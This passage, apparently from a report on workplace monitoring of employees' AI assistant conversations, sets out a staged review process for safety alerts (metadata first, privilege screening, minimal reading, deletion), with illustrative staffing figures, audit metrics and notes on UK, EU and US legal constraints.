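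| 4. Screen for privilege | Lawyer with no part in the matter | Release the text, withhold it, or only answer a question about it | Screening starts after the reviewer has read the text |
| 5. Read the least needed | Security reviewer | Stop, or ask to see more | The reviewer reads the whole session out of curiosity |
| 6. Decide | Head of security | Clear the employee, contain the problem, or investigate | The company treats a suspicion as proof |
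| 7. Record | Security reviewer | What a later auditor will need | The reviewer pastes the conversation into the ticket |
| 8. Delete | Records manager | Delete now, or keep for a stated reason | Copies survive in tickets, emails and screenshots |

Metadata is information about a conversation other than its text, such as the account, the time, the device, the network address and the number of requests. In *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, the ICO suggests a similar order for phone calls. Employers would look at itemised call records before recording any calls, and use those records to narrow any further monitoring.

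In the analyst's case, the metadata would show an ordinary laptop on the office network at eleven in the morning. The reviewer would phone the analyst, learn about the security test, and confirm it with the deal team. The reviewer might then write in the ticket, "Cyber alert, 11:10. Authorised test, confirmed by phone with the deal team. Text not opened. Closed 11:25." An auditor could check that decision without learning which company the group wants to buy.

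If the requests came from a foreign server at three in the morning, the reviewer should disable the key at once. That doesn't require reading any text, and the group can issue a new key if the alarm turns out to be false. The reviewer can then ask for access to the text to find out what the thief took. If the manager can't be reached and patients may be at risk, the reviewer should be able to open the text immediately, as long as the manager examines the decision the next day.

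If the employee may be the culprit, the manager can approve reading the text before anyone calls the employee, but should write down why. Before the company takes any action against the employee, it should show them the relevant passage and hear their explanation. The reviewer may have misunderstood the passage, particularly if the employee does specialised work.

### Who screens privileged material

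The group's security staff can usually read the lawyers' memo without endangering its privilege, because the group is the client. But the group weakens its claim that it kept the advice confidential if it lets people who don't need the memo read it. The material is even more sensitive when the advice concerns a dispute with the security department itself, or when a law firm's reviewer who works for one client opens a file about that client's opponent.

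A privilege screening team reads such material before the investigators do. US prosecutors use a similar arrangement, often called a filter team, when they seize a lawyer's files. At the hospital group, the team could be one in-house lawyer and a deputy, neither of whom works on the acquisition. A smaller company could use an outside law firm.

The screening team has to receive legal advice before anyone else reads it, so the company has to identify it without reading the text. Metadata can help if it shows that the assistant retrieved files from the legal department's folders, or emails to or from a lawyer's address. The company will still miss some advice this way, such as a paragraph that someone pasted in without its heading. A reviewer who comes across legal advice should stop reading and send the case to the screening team.

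Often the screening lawyer doesn't need to release any text. The reviewer could ask, "Did the clinic chain agree to a test of these servers on this date?" The lawyer would find the email and answer yes or no. This takes longer than handing over the file, but the memo and the price stay with the lawyer, who has a professional duty to keep them secret.

Sometimes the privilege belongs to the employee. If the analyst used the assistant to prepare questions for a personal lawyer about a pay dispute, the group would be the opposing party, and even its in-house lawyers should not read them. An outside lawyer should screen them instead. In the United States, courts often consider whether the employer warned staff that it might read their messages, so a clear monitoring notice can make it harder for an employee to claim privilege. The group's notice should advise employees not to use the assistant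 for personal legal matters.

The screening team could also handle draft complaints, union business and medical questions. These may not be legally privileged, but a reviewer in the employee's chain of command shouldn't be the first to see them.

### A staffing example

The following figures are illustrative. A company has 20,000 employees, who each have 15 conversations a day with the assistant, or 300,000 in total. The monitoring flags 0.01% of them, or 30 a day. The reviewers close 80% of these using metadata and open the other 6. At 20 minutes each, the reading takes two hours a day. In a year of 250 working days, the reviewers open 1,500 conversations.

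The workload depends heavily on the first two assumptions:

| Conversations that raise an alert | Alerts closed using metadata | Opened per day | Reading time per day | Opened per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80% | 6 | 2 hours | 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 15 | 5 hours | 3,750 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 60 | 20 hours | 15,000 |

If each metadata check takes five minutes, the 30 checks in the first row take two and a half hours, which is longer than the reading takes. One full-time reviewer could do both the checks and the reading, but the company would also need the manager, the lawyer and at least two more trained people to cover holidays, nights and weekends.

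The loss of privacy is harder to see in a budget. If each of the 1,500 conversations belonged to a different employee, colleagues would read something written by 7.5% of the workforce every year. But the flagged conversations would probably be concentrated among people whose normal work looks suspicious, such as security engineers, pharmacists and fraud investigators. A security engineer whose colleagues read their conversations every month may reasonably feel under suspicion, or go back to a personal account. The company could prevent many of these alerts by giving reviewers a calendar of authorised tests and a list of the teams that handle dangerous material.

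### Signs that the process is going wrong

The company should give a few figures every three months to its data protection officer and to the works council or other staff representatives. Neither depends on the security department, so they are more likely to ask difficult questions about the results.

- **Opened cases that were innocent.** If 1,470 of the 1,500 opened conversations turn out to be harmless, the share is 98%. As with provider review, a high share is normal, though less acceptable for suspected fraud than for suspected weapons work. If one kind of alert is always innocent, the company should ask the provider to fix the detection or let reviewers close such cases from metadata. A sudden fall can also be a bad sign, because reviewers may have started to count minor rule-breaking as misuse to justify what they read.
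- **Access without a ticket.** In the audit log for the stored conversations, the auditor should first filter out the monitoring software, which opens them all the time. Every remaining entry should match an approved ticket. Even one that doesn't needs an explanation, since Ring discovered its spying employees only through their colleagues.
- **Alerts left unread.** The age of the oldest unread alert is more informative than the average, which can hide one that has waited for a month. Reviewers can bring both figures down by closing alerts in bulk without checking them. A planted test alert every month would show whether anyone is looking.
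- **Safety alerts used for ordinary discipline.** The personnel department should report every disciplinary case that relies on an AI conversation. The auditor can then count those in which the allegation had nothing to do with the alert, such as a cyber alert that led to a warning about job-hunting at work.

The last figure matters most to employees, because a company that stores everyone's conversations will be tempted to find more uses for them. The UK Government warns employers against such "scope-creep". Baker McKenzie reports that Italy's regulator has already issued a warning over an AI plug-in that analysed the sentiment of employees' messages. Under the EU AI Act, software intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour can count as high-risk. A company that turned its safety alerts into a score for each employee could therefore take on the Act's high-risk duties when they start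 to apply in December 2027. Covington notes that these include informing the works council before using the system.

The rule against other uses needs a narrow exception. If a reviewer investigating a stolen key finds that a pharmacist is stealing morphine, the hospital group can't ignore it. Spain's Supreme Court took a similar approach to security cameras, according to Baker McKenzie. It accepted that an employer could use footage of a flagrant, serious offence to dismiss someone for theft, provided the cameras were visible, signs warned of them, and the monitoring was justified, necessary and proportionate. The group could allow other uses only for serious crimes and dangers to patients, and only with the approval of someone outside both security and personnel.

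The limits also have to cover the company's other monitoring tools. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists products that let a company monitor its employees' Claude activity, including tools for preventing data leaks and for finding evidence in lawsuits. If the hospital group restricts only its safety alerts, a manager who can't get approval to open the analyst's conversation might find the same text through one of these products. The group should require the same approval for searches in these products as for opening alerts, and its count of access without a ticket should include those searches.
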